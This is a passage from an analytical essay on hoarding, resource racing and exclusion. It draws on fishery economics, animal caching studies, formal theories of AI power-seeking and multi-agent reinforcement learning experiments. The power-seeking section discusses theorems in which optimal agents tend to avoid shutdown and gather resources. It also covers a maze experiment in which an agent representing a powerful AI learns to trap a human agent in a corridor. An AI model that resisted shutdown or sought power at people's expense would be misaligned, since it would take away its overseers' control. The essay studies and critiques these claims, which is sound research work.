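Amir and Nannerup show that if all users commit in advance to a schedule of catches, the race disappears and each user leaves as much as it would under the best joint plan. Without commitment, when one user leaves a fish in the water, the others catch more next season, so the user who left it gets only part of the benefit. Under fixed schedules, the others can't respond this way, so the user who left the fish gets the whole benefit.

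This creates a difficulty for the yoked control, in which a lone agent faces a recording of rivals' takings. Suppose two foragers share 12 units of grain for two seasons. No grain grows, they value both seasons equally, and they divide whatever is left in the second season. With logarithmic rewards, each takes 4 units in the first season and 2 in the second. If a recording that removes 4 units and then 2 replaces one forager, the other has 6 units to itself. It now does best by taking 3 units each season, so it takes less in the first season than before, even though it faces the same losses.

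A gap between live and yoked foragers therefore doesn't prove that foragers learn skills from live rivals that they couldn't learn from a recording. Two perfect planners would show the same gap, because the one with the live rival has to allow for that rival eating what it leaves.

Memory also lets competing users avoid the race. In Cave (1987), *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, users of the same fishery can base their catches on what the others caught before. Two users can agree to take less and threaten to return to the race if either breaks the agreement. With α = 0.95 and γ = 0.947, the threat is strong enough to sustain full restraint. Agents that respond only to the size of the stock cannot make this threat, because they have no record of who depleted it.

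### From racing to hoarding

The users in these fishing games consume their catch immediately, so the games explain fast appropriation but not hoarding. A race can produce hoarding only if the users can store what they take.

Return to the field and give each forager a granary. A unit left in the field becomes G units by next season, when all n foragers share it equally. A unit in the granary becomes R units and belongs to its owner. Leaving a unit in the field therefore gives a forager G/n later, and storing it gives R. Storing is the better way to provide for next season if

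R > G/n.

If standing grain grows by half and the granary keeps 90%, G is 1.5 and R is 0.9. A lone forager leaves its surplus in the field. With a second forager, a unit left there is worth only 0.75 to the forager that left it, which is less than 0.9, so both fill their granaries. If raids then reduce R to 0.5 on average, leaving grain in the field is better again.

Safe granaries can leave both foragers worse off. The table shows how much each eats when the field starts with 12 units, rewards are logarithmic and there is no discounting.

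| Arrangement | Eaten this season | Eaten next season | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.60 |
| They race, without granaries | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.48 |
| They race, with safe granaries | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.09 |

Without granaries, the foragers leave 4 units in the field because they can use only a limited amount at once. Granaries let them harvest the whole field, and they do so even though they lose the growth, because neither can gain by leaving grain that the other would take.

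### Storing among thieves

Biologists have studied a harder case, in which animals store food that others can find. Many rodents and birds are scatter-hoarders, which hide seeds in numerous small, unguarded caches. A cheat can avoid this effort by storing nothing and eating from others' caches. Andersson and Krebs concluded from a 1978 model that scatter-hoarding can evolve when owners are substantially more likely than other foragers to find their own caches. This is the owner's recovery advantage. *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding* (Zwolak, Clement and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as one of the first attempts to explain why cheats do not take over.

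A simplified case shows why an owner needs the advantage. It is not Andersson and Krebs's own model, but it leads to the same conclusion. Five animals live together, and one of them makes a store worth 10 at a cost of 2. It recovers a share p, and its four neighbours divide the rest equally. The hoarder gains 10p − 2, so storing pays once p is above 20%. Each neighbour gains 10(1 − p)/4 without doing any work. The hoarder does better than its neighbours only if

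10p − 2 > 2.5(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 36%. At p = 30%, for example, the hoarder gains 1 and each neighbour gains 1.75. Storing has made the hoarder better off and the animals around it better off still.

The general condition for beating the neighbours is that p must exceed

1/n + (cost/value) × (n − 1)/n.

An owner with no recovery advantage finds 1/n of its own store, the same share as everyone else. If storing takes any effort, that share is never enough to make it worthwhile, however valuable the store is. In this example, an agent that learns only from its own return has a reason to store if it recovers more than 20% of its store, whereas one with a relative payoff must recover more than 36%. The second threshold is higher because a relative payoff counts the thieves' gains from the hoarder's work against the hoarder.

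At the 36% threshold, the owner finds 2.25 times as much of its store as any one neighbour does. Most rodent studies that Zwolak and colleagues cite found an advantage of only two to four times, so some rodents would fall short at these costs. The advantage was larger in willow tits and Siberian jays, where owners found five to seven times as much of their caches as thieves did, according to earlier measurements reviewed in *The Effect of Dominance on Food Hoarding* (Brodin, Lundborg and Clark, 2001). The comparison is rough, because real costs and group sizes differ from those in the example.

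Owners can gain an advantage over rivals by remembering where they hid food, keeping to separate areas or preferring different kinds of hiding place. Some rodents keep their food in one larder and guard it, so they are excluding rivals as well as hoarding. *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers* notes that rivals raid scattered caches more often than guarded larders. One of the two species in *The effects of seed detectability and seed traits on hoarding preference* tends to put seeds in larders if others of its kind could easily find them buried.

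Scattering food has its own advantage, because a thief is unlikely to find all of it. Daly, Jacobs and colleagues (1992) gave nine kangaroo rats dyed food to store and traced the dye in the droppings of other animals. Thieves had taken a great deal from five of the nine, but even those five used their caches at least as much as any thief did. *A search game model of the scatter hoarder's problem* (2012) treats hiding as a contest in which the owner must recover a minimum amount to survive the winter. In some cases the owner's best strategy is to bury a decoy nut above the ones it wants to keep.

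An animal can also respond to possible theft by storing less. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that depend heavily on stored seeds, normally cache less when a potential thief is present. *Clark's Nutcrackers (Nucifraga columbiana) Flexibly Adapt Caching Behavior to a Cooperative Context* reports an experiment in which each bird shared caches with a partner and kept caching at its usual rate. Courtship might explain some of the males' behaviour, but the presence of another bird alone did not make the nutcrackers cache less.

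### Is a recovery advantage necessary?

Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, argues that hoarders can spread through a population of non-hoarders without memory or any other special means of retrieval, provided winters are very severe. The simplified case suggests how this could happen. If a severe winter raises the value of the store from 10 to 20, an owner that recovers only its equal share of 20% gains 4 but uses up 2 in storing, for a net gain of 2. Each of its neighbours gains the full 4, so the hoarder still does worse than they do. But in a large population most animals belong to groups with no hoarder and gain nothing, so the hoarder does better than most.

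This advantage shrinks as hoarding spreads, because more cheats have a hoarder to rob. Smulders argues that small groups and separate feeding areas stop cheats from benefiting once hoarding is established. Brodin and colleagues accept that hoarders could invade in such a model, and describe the outcome as a mixture of hoarders and thieves, but they doubt that hoarding without a retrieval advantage is realistic.

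Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003) raise a different challenge in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*. They found that thieves often take between 2% and 30% of cached food per day. At 2%, an owner would have about 13% of its caches left after 100 days, and at 30%, less than 3% after ten. At these rates, a modest recovery advantage cannot do much for an animal that stores food for months. Vander Wall and Jenkins propose instead that hoarders rob one another, so that their caches become a common supply even though every animal acts selfishly.

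Selfish animals could maintain this arrangement if storing took little effort. Suppose all five animals store 10 units each, storing uses up 1 unit per animal, and everyone finds an equal share of the stores. Each gains 9. If one stops storing, it gets a fifth of the remaining 40 units, or 8, so it does better to keep storing. But its neighbours then gain only 7 each. The animal that stopped is worse off than before but gains more than its neighbours, so not storing can spread if animals compete mainly with their neighbours.

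The hypothesis also predicts that animals will put their effort into stealing from others rather than preventing theft. Zwolak and colleagues point to several behaviours that reduce theft and appear to take effort, which is evidence against this prediction.

Their own explanation depends on environmental variability. Many trees produce huge seed crops in some years and very little in others, a pattern known as masting. Zwolak and colleagues model mice that eat up to a certain number of seeds each autumn and cache the rest. Food is scarce between large crops, which gives the mice a reason to store seeds. Many starve, so few thieves are left when the next large crop arrives. The survivors then have more seeds than they can use for immediate reproduction, so they lose little by caching. Fewer thieves and surplus seeds both favour caching, especially when the large crops are far apart and much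 bigger than the small ones.

### When only one animal can steal

Brodin and colleagues consider a pair of unequal birds. A dominant bird can feed in a subordinate's area and take food from its caches, but the subordinate cannot do the same. Each area contains 10,000 food items that the birds did not store. Hoarding exposes a bird to predators and uses energy. Under the main assumptions, a bird that nobody robs should store 30,000 items.

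If owners are no better than others at recovering the food they stored, the subordinate should still store 30,000 items however long the dominant spends robbing it. The dominant takes the same proportion of stored and unstored food, so robbery reduces how much the subordinate eats but doesn't change the best hoard size. The dominant should store nothing and live partly on food it takes from the subordinate.

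The result changes when the owner recovers four items for every one the thief takes from its caches. The dominant should then store 22,943 items and the subordinate 31,615. The subordinate stores only about 5% more than a bird that nobody robs, while the dominant stores 24% less, so most of the gap arises because the dominant stores less. Brodin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the subordinate's need to hedge against theft. The subordinate's small increase fits the earlier examples, since the dominant now takes half the unstored food the two birds find together but only a fifth of the stored food.

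If the birds can anticipate a harsher winter, the gap between how much the dominant and the subordinate should store narrows. With no unstored food, the dominant should store almost as much as the subordinate. If each area has more than about 18,250 items of unstored food, the dominant should stop storing. If the winter is unexpectedly harsh, it is too late to store more, so the dominant should spend more of its time robbing the subordinate.

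Brodin and colleagues know of no species in which high-ranking animals refrain from storing, and they take this as a sign that real hoarders have a recovery advantage. Field evidence on rank is mixed. Subordinate willow tits stored more than dominants when feeding naturally, but dominants stored more at feeders that researchers opened only briefly. A bird that controls a short-lived supply can take more of it, regardless of how much it needs a store.

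Body fat is a cleaner comparison because rivals cannot steal it. Subordinate willow tits carry more fat than dominants, and Brodin and colleagues attribute this to dominants having first claim on food the flock finds. Subordinates cannot rely on that food, so they keep a larger reserve.

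## Does the theory of power-seeking need more than one agent?

The saving and fishing models assume that the agent wants food. Theories of power-seeking are about what would be useful to an agent with almost any goal, and the best-known of them is about a single agent.

### How POWER measures a position

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they consider many reward functions, each of which gives every state of the world its own reward, and calculate how well an agent starting in state s could do under each one. Their measure is

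POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the highest expected return available from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over the reward functions. The formula leaves out the current reward because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front converts the return to the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave s collects R(s) at every step, for a return of R(s)/(1 − γ). The formula converts this return back to R(s), which averages 0.5, so a dead end has a POWER of 0.5. A very patient agent that can settle in whichever of n states has the highest reward has a POWER of about n/(n + 1), the average of the highest of n such rewards.

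The agent is now on a three-by-three grid. At each step it can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right.

| Position | Cells it can occupy next | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Edge | 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Corner | 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| A dead end off the grid | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An impatient agent cares only about the next step, so it benefits from having many neighbouring cells. A patient agent loses little by taking many steps to reach its favourite cell, so where it starts hardly matters unless it starts in a dead end.

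Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI calculated POWER in a maze and found that it was highest at the junctions for a short-sighted agent and near the middle of the maze for a far-sighted one. Harris suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for the few positions near the middle. But the stakes could be small. Turner and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can step back and forth between two cells, the cells' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

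The same limit applies to a granary. If a forager can always use up or replace a sack in one step, having five sacks instead of none adds at most 0.05 to its POWER at γ = 0.99. As in the saving problem, the store can be worth much more if running out could kill the forager, because death is irreversible.

### What the theorem proves

Suppose an agent reaches a fork. The left path leads to one place where it must stay forever, and the right path leads to a choice of two such places. The three places have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. The 3 is on the right in four of the six possible orders, so going right is best in two thirds of them. If the right path led to nine places, going right would be best in nine tenths of the possible orders.

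Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, and the agent has no other way to reach either set. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

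A second theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It requires less similarity between the two sets of futures, and it implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if the agent can never leave that state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. If we keep the game's rules but replace its score with arbitrary rewards, avoiding immediate death is still best under most choices of reward. The ghosts are hazards that follow the rules of the game, much like hail or rats in the forager's world.

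So the theorems don't require a rival, a random shock, or an agent that is unsure of its goals. Each agent knows its own reward function, and the formula averages over the goals it might have had.

This also means that seeking power is not the same as hoarding. Discussing the maze results, Harris suggests that an agent devoted to one goal would first build up its POWER and then spend all of it on the goal. For example, a forager that wanted to plant the largest possible field would collect seed for years and then plant all of it.

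Each extra option also adds less than the one before. For a patient agent, a second place to settle adds about 0.17 to its POWER, while a tenth adds less than 0.01. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future might still pursue the tenth option, because the time spent getting there doesn't lower that average. An agent that discounts the future has to weigh the delay. Impatience also kept the solitary savers' buffers bounded.

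Resources do not appear in the theorems. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. They add that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower others.

### What an opponent adds

Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, extended POWER to Bayesian games, in which several players each have a private goal. A player's power is the reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if it chose its best action against the others' current strategies. Stavrianos considers the constant-sum case, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number C.

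The theorem is that the players' powers add up to at least C, and to exactly C only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof is short. A player's best action earns at least as much as its current strategy, so

power of player i ≥ expected reward of player i.

Adding this up over all the players gives

total power ≥ total expected reward = C.

The two sides are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is doing as well as it can against the others.

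For example, suppose an owner hides a sack of grain in one of two pits and a thief searches one of them. Whoever gets the sack earns 1 and the other earns 0, so C is 1.

| Owner hides it on the left | Thief searches on the left | Owner's power | Thief's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% of the time | 40% of the time | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 80% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
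| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the owner always keeps the sack, but the thief could always take it by searching the other pit, so the total counts the same sack twice. As the players correct their mistakes, the double counting disappears. If the owner in the third row starts hiding the sack at random, the owner gains no power, but the thief's power falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

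Once both play well, either can gain power only at the other's expense. With a third pit, the thief would find the sack one time in three, so the owner's power would rise from a half to two thirds and the thief's would fall to a third. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity and suggests it explains why agents might not fight over resources until they become fairly advanced.

The result requires the players' interests to be completely opposed, so it applies directly to chess and other contests in which agents train only to win. Two foragers sharing a field that regrows don't meet this condition, because both can eat more if both show restraint.

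At the other extreme, Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards would each have as much power as if they controlled everyone's actions, but this can't be true at every equilibrium. If two teammates each earn 4 when both farm, 2 when both forage and 0 otherwise, they can get stuck foraging. Each then has a power of 2, because switching to farming alone would earn it nothing.

Agents with different goals could also all be powerful if they were willing to defer to one another. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each of them can get any pizza they want. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not give way, so the presence of other agents is not enough on its own to make power scarce.

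### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER for two agents in a maze of 31 cells. Agent H, representing a human, learned the best policy for each of many reward functions while agent A, representing a powerful AI, moved at random. They then froze H's policies and trained A against each of them. They chose this order because they assumed a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem not to change.

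Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though the two agents' reward functions were statistically unrelated. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER across all the positions the pair could occupy, where −1 means perfect opposition and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
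| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could share a cell, H had less POWER if A was at a junction, where A had more choices. H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood next to it in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, with H in the same cell both times. A's POWER depended very little on where H was.

Forbidding the agents to share a cell had opposite effects at the two discount factors. Short-sighted agents got in each other's way when close together, and H's POWER with A beside it fell to 0.640, below the 0.651 with A at the junction. Because both agents did better by keeping apart, their interests conflicted slightly less.

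Far-sighted agents came into greater conflict. The maze had a dead-end corridor, and A could trap H there by standing at the entrance. A's POWER was highest when H was in the corridor and A was two steps away from blocking it, and H's POWER in those cells was low. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed this pattern emerge fairly abruptly as they raised the discount factor above 0.9. Harris adds that A valued being able to block the corridor, but valued its own freedom of movement more than actually blocking it.

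Trapping H is a form of exclusion, and an agent alone in the maze would have had no such reason to value the entrance. However, much of the conflict in the table comes from how the experiment defines goals. Harris and simonsdsuo gave each agent a separate random reward for every combination of the two agents' positions. H might earn 0.9 for standing in a cell while A is at the entrance to the maze, and 0.2 for the same cell after A has taken one step. Each agent's reward therefore depends on where the other is, even when they cannot touch.

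Foragers rewarded for their own meals do not have goals like this. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the two could pass through each other, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the correlation would be zero. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore do not show that unrelated private goals lead to conflict. The blocked corridor is better evidence, because an agent with a private goal would also be worse off if trapped.

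H was also unusually vulnerable because it could not learn to stay out of the corridor once A had learned to block it, whereas in self-play both agents would keep adapting. Harris and simonsdsuo call their conclusions anecdotal and say they have not investigated the effect systematically. They also report that the conflict over positions disappears when the agents' goals are perfectly aligned.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

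Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex worlds, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over because researchers keep improving training. Many of the savers in Kuriksha's simulation settled on bad policies, which is a reason for caution.

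Treating the reward as the agent's goal is also a problem, as Turner now warns in a notice at the top of Stavrianos's article. According to Turner, a reward during training strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, and the agent need not end up wanting the reward. If so, counting reward functions shows which behaviour would score best under most of them, but to predict what a trained agent will do, we would also need to know which goals training tends to produce.

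In a 2022 experiment, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how the agent kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. It had learned to gather more of a resource than its task required, in a game with no rival. The theorems about POWER don't explain this, because surplus keys opened no further chests. A better explanation is that picking up keys had regularly led to reward in training.

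### Which kinds of power would most agents choose?

Tarsney avoids some of the assumptions of reinforcement learning by treating a position as the set of lotteries that an agent in it could bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. A forager with two sacks has more power in this sense than a forager with one, provided it can throw a sack away without losing anything else.

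Tarsney's results also don't require a rival. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Some resources, such as money, may improve an agent's prospects whatever it wants. In the ideal case, where such resources extend the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose them and will accept some risk to get them if the risk is small enough.

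Most real choices open some options and close others. For example, grain takes time to gather, and a forager that guards a granary cannot travel. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict agents' choices when we know almost nothing about their goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each.

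| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of making one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A forager that only wants to avoid starving is easy to satisfy, and a modest store of food may be all the power it needs. A forager that wants a single rare outcome has more reason to keep gathering whatever makes that outcome more likely. We cannot predict which kind of power an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

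Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power, but concludes that it may be of limited use for prediction. The claim is most informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, and least informative in a world with many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and can rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. Rivals can therefore make power-seeking harder to predict, even though they also create new reasons for it.

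### Is useful power worth pursuing?

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would actually pursue it. Arguments about power-seeking often conflate the two. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if able to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. An argument that AI systems will disempower humanity needs the even stronger claim that they will pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

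Tarsney's framework offers a partial reply. An agent's ranking of outcomes includes everything it cares about, so the robber's victims already count. Robbing the bank removes Thorstad's option of having the money without harming anyone, so it doesn't only add options. If an action adds options without removing any, a rational agent has no reason to refuse it. The disagreement is then about how often agents get such a choice, and Tarsney agrees that it is rare. Tarsney also acknowledges that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, a possibility the framework leaves out.

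Thorstad's most direct objection to Turner and colleagues is an example called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. We could then make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, we admit that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will want.

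This is a serious problem for arguments that count relabelled states. We could use the same method to make starvation look attractive by listing a thousand slightly different ways to starve. The problem does not affect Tarsney's simpler argument that a forager with two sacks can do everything a forager with one can, because that argument compares the same outcomes on both sides. But the simpler argument covers fewer choices, and we cannot use it to rank Dreamland against the outside world if each offers outcomes that the other lacks.

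Thorstad also objects that we learn little about how an agent is likely to turn out by rearranging its rewards. If someone would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, upbringing and moral learning made the opposite preference unlikely. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming.

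The example of the agent that collected keys suggests another reply, which does not depend on random goals. Resources are useful for many tasks, so agents will often gather them shortly before earning a reward, and training may reinforce the gathering itself. Thorstad accepts that goals can generalise badly in this way, but argues that the known examples come mostly from very simple agents and that training in a wider range of situations makes such errors less likely. Wider training should help if it includes situations where the agent does better to leave a surplus alone, but variety alone gives the agent no reason to learn when to stop if gathering more increases its reward in every situation.

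## What was learned in similar resource worlds with one agent and with many?

Theories of power describe what would be useful to an agent, but researchers have to train agents to find out what they learn to take. A few have done this in similar resource worlds with one agent and with many. In most of these worlds, agents immediately eat whatever they collect, so the research is mainly about how agents take resources quickly, hold back or keep others out. These results offer little evidence about hoarding.

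### An orchard with one learner or twelve

In the simulated orchard of Perolat and colleagues, an agent earns one point per apple. An apple grows back only if others remain within a radius of two squares, and the chance of regrowth depends on how many there are.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No regrowth until the next episode |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
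| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Suppose a patch has six spots, all close enough to help one another regrow. An agent that eats all six apples gets nothing more from the patch. If it always leaves three, each of the three empty spots has a 5% chance of refilling at each step, so the agent collects 0.15 apples per step on average, or about 150 over an episode of 1,000 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, eating three now and then eating the regrowth is worth about 18 apples, compared with 6 for eating them all now. At γ = 0.9, it is worth only about 4.4, so even a lone agent does better by eating all six.

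Suppose a rival has a fixed chance of stripping the patch at each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 should still leave three apples if that chance is below about 3.8%, or once every 26 steps. If the chance is higher, it should eat all six before the rival does. Hail that destroyed the patch equally often would change the best policy in the same way.

Perolat and colleagues trained a lone agent on a small map, where even an agent moving at random would sometimes eat every apple. The trained agent steadily increased its return and came close to the best possible policy, which keeps the orchard productive. It received no reward for restraint itself, but leaving apples on the ground let it eat more in the long run because no other agent could eat the ones that grew back.

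Twelve agents on a larger map went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, apples remained plentiful. The agents moved at random to begin with and gradually learned to head for the densest clusters. Their beam, which removes another player for 25 steps, didn't help them, and they soon stopped firing it.

Then each agent became better at harvesting, and together they stripped the orchard so quickly that all of them were worse off. At the worst point, the orchard was bare about 500 steps into each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

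The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500. The agents learned to tag a competitor when apples were scarce and eat the apples it would have taken. They later tagged one another even when apples were more plentiful, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. Perolat and colleagues explain that tagging reduced the number of agents harvesting at once. If each agent were tagged ten times in an episode, it would miss a quarter of the 1,000 steps, and on average only nine of the twelve agents would be in the orchard. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents often stripped the orchard before the episode ended. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that the agents had learned restraint.

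In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, and it generally maintained a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. The agent with the beam covered less ground than the others but collected more apples.

Agents with rivals learned first to take apples quickly and later to drive one another away. An agent harvested with restraint when it had sole control of the apples, either because it was alone or because it could keep the others out. The reward was one point per apple in every case, but the cases differed in who could expect to eat the apples that grew back.

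Walls also made exclusion easier. Perolat and colleagues divided the orchard into regions and varied the number of entrances. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one such map the others eventually caught up, but on another, where one region was more productive than the rest, they never did. When there were more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

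Perolat and colleagues also measured how tagging affected returns once the agents had learned to do it. After 3,000 episodes, an agent got a higher return with a policy that used the beam than with one that did not, whatever mix of policies the other agents used. So if every agent chose for itself, all twelve would tag. Yet the group did best when seven of the twelve did not tag. An agent that learns to exclude others can therefore raise its own return while lowering the group's average.

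These results date from 2017, and later work supports the collapse more firmly than the recovery. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced both with a deep Q-network, the type of learner Perolat and colleagues had used. This form of Q-learning trains a neural network repeatedly on stored experience. When Caftory and colleagues switched to proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from recent experience, the agents stripped the orchard and never recovered, even with prolonged training and different settings. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once every agent is greedy, such a learner sees only the results of greed and so cannot learn restraint. What happens late in training may therefore depend as much on the learning method as on the presence of rivals.

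### Two players and scarce apples

Leibo and colleagues studied exclusion more directly in Gathering, a game for two players. Each apple is worth one point and reappears after a fixed time, however many others are left, so unlike in the orchard, eating quickly can't ruin the supply. A player hit twice by its rival's beam leaves the game for a set time.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a tagged player stayed out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents fired more when apples were scarce or when a tagged player stayed out longer. Most of these differences appeared early in training and persisted. When aggression changed later, it almost always increased.

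Whether an agent gains apples by tagging a rival depends on how long the rival is removed and how quickly apples reappear. Suppose two agents each collect 0.1 apples per step, and one spends ten steps chasing and tagging the other, giving up one apple. If the rival then stays out for 25 steps, the attacker can eat the rival's share, an extra 2.5 apples. If the rival stays out for only five steps, the attacker gains 0.5 apples, less than it gave up. If apples reappear faster than one agent can pick them, removing the rival gains nothing.

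The attacker also has to wait for its reward. In the example with a 25-step absence, the extra apples are worth 2.0 to an agent with γ = 0.99 and the lost ones 0.96, so it should attack. At γ = 0.9, the extra apples are worth 0.32 and the lost ones 0.65, so it should keep picking. Leibo and colleagues also found in training that more patient agents were more aggressive, unless apples were very abundant. Patience can therefore lead an agent to attack rivals more, even though it can also lead it to use a resource more sparingly.

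Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the skill needed to aim at a moving opponent. An agent can pick apples peacefully while barely noticing its rival. But agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less aggressive, apparently because the extra experience helped them avoid shots more than it helped them aim.

Gathering has no single-agent condition. Its main contribution is to show that a rival's presence produces much aggression only if the rival is taking something the agent could otherwise have had and the agent can remove the rival for long enough to benefit.

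### Adding players to the same field

The closest recent comparison of solitary and competitive training is by Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They used Commons Harvest, an orchard with four large and two small patches of apples. A patch regrows faster when more of its apples remain, but once empty, it stays empty for the rest of the episode. They trained one agent on this map, then added others one at a time until there were seven. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, and they repeated the sequence with five random seeds.

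The lone agent collected more apples than any group did in total. Groups of two to four still did well in all five runs, but with five or more agents the harvest collapsed. These larger groups quickly ate every apple, including the last in each patch, so nothing grew back. As in the fishing games, each agent bears only part of the loss its overharvesting causes, and Willis and colleagues explain that this share shrinks as the group grows.

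In Levhari and Mirman's fishing game, each extra user, starting with the second, lowered the share of fish left in the water. The orchard shows more of a threshold, perhaps because a patch with one apple can recover and an empty one cannot. In both cases, the number of rivals matters as well as their presence. Comparing one agent with three in this orchard might suggest that rivals do little harm, whereas comparing one with seven would suggest that they do a lot of harm.

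Willis and colleagues also trained agents alone, then continued their training directly in the full group. Although these agents had already learned how patches regrow, they did not settle into cooperative harvesting unless they shared some of their rewards. Learning to manage an orchard alone was therefore not enough to preserve restraint when training continued with rivals.

However, the map stayed the same size as the group grew, so with seven agents there were a seventh as many apples per agent as with one. Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024), in *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, avoided this problem by giving one agent 500 units of a resource and ten agents a total of 5,000. The resource grows by 0.5% per step. Each agent uses 2 units of energy per step and can gather up to 5.

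The resource starts at 500 units and initially grows by 2.5 units per step. An agent that gathers only the 2 units it needs per step can survive indefinitely. An agent that always gathers 5 uses up the resource after about 140 steps. By then it has stored about 500 units of energy, which keep it alive for another 260 steps before it starves.

Each agent had only one life to learn in. Nearly all lone agents without memory of earlier steps learned to gather as fast as possible and died. In one set of 30 runs, 16% survived all 1,000 steps, but only because they had failed to learn this greedy policy. When Payne and colleagues gave lone agents a memory of the last 25 observations, the agents often responded to the shrinking supply in time and found a sustainable policy. Groups of ten with the same type of memory still usually used up the resource, and agents survived to the end in only 14% of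 runs. The groups had to last 3,000 steps and the lone agents 1,000, so the survival rates aren't directly comparable.

The lone agents without memory stripped their own fields, so a learner can exhaust a resource without rivals. Payne and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, which restarted the world after each death, lone agents learned restraint after starving a few times. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent also had many fresh orchards to learn from. An agent with sole control of a resource has a reason to hold back, but it may have to ruin the resource several times before it learns to do so.

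Payne and colleagues' experiment is also the only one of these in which agents can build up a large reserve of energy. Other agents can't take that reserve, and the greedy agents hoard far more than they currently need. But their reward is the logarithm of the energy they hold, so training directly rewards holding energy. The result is therefore no evidence that an agent rewarded for eating would learn to hoard, with or without rivals.

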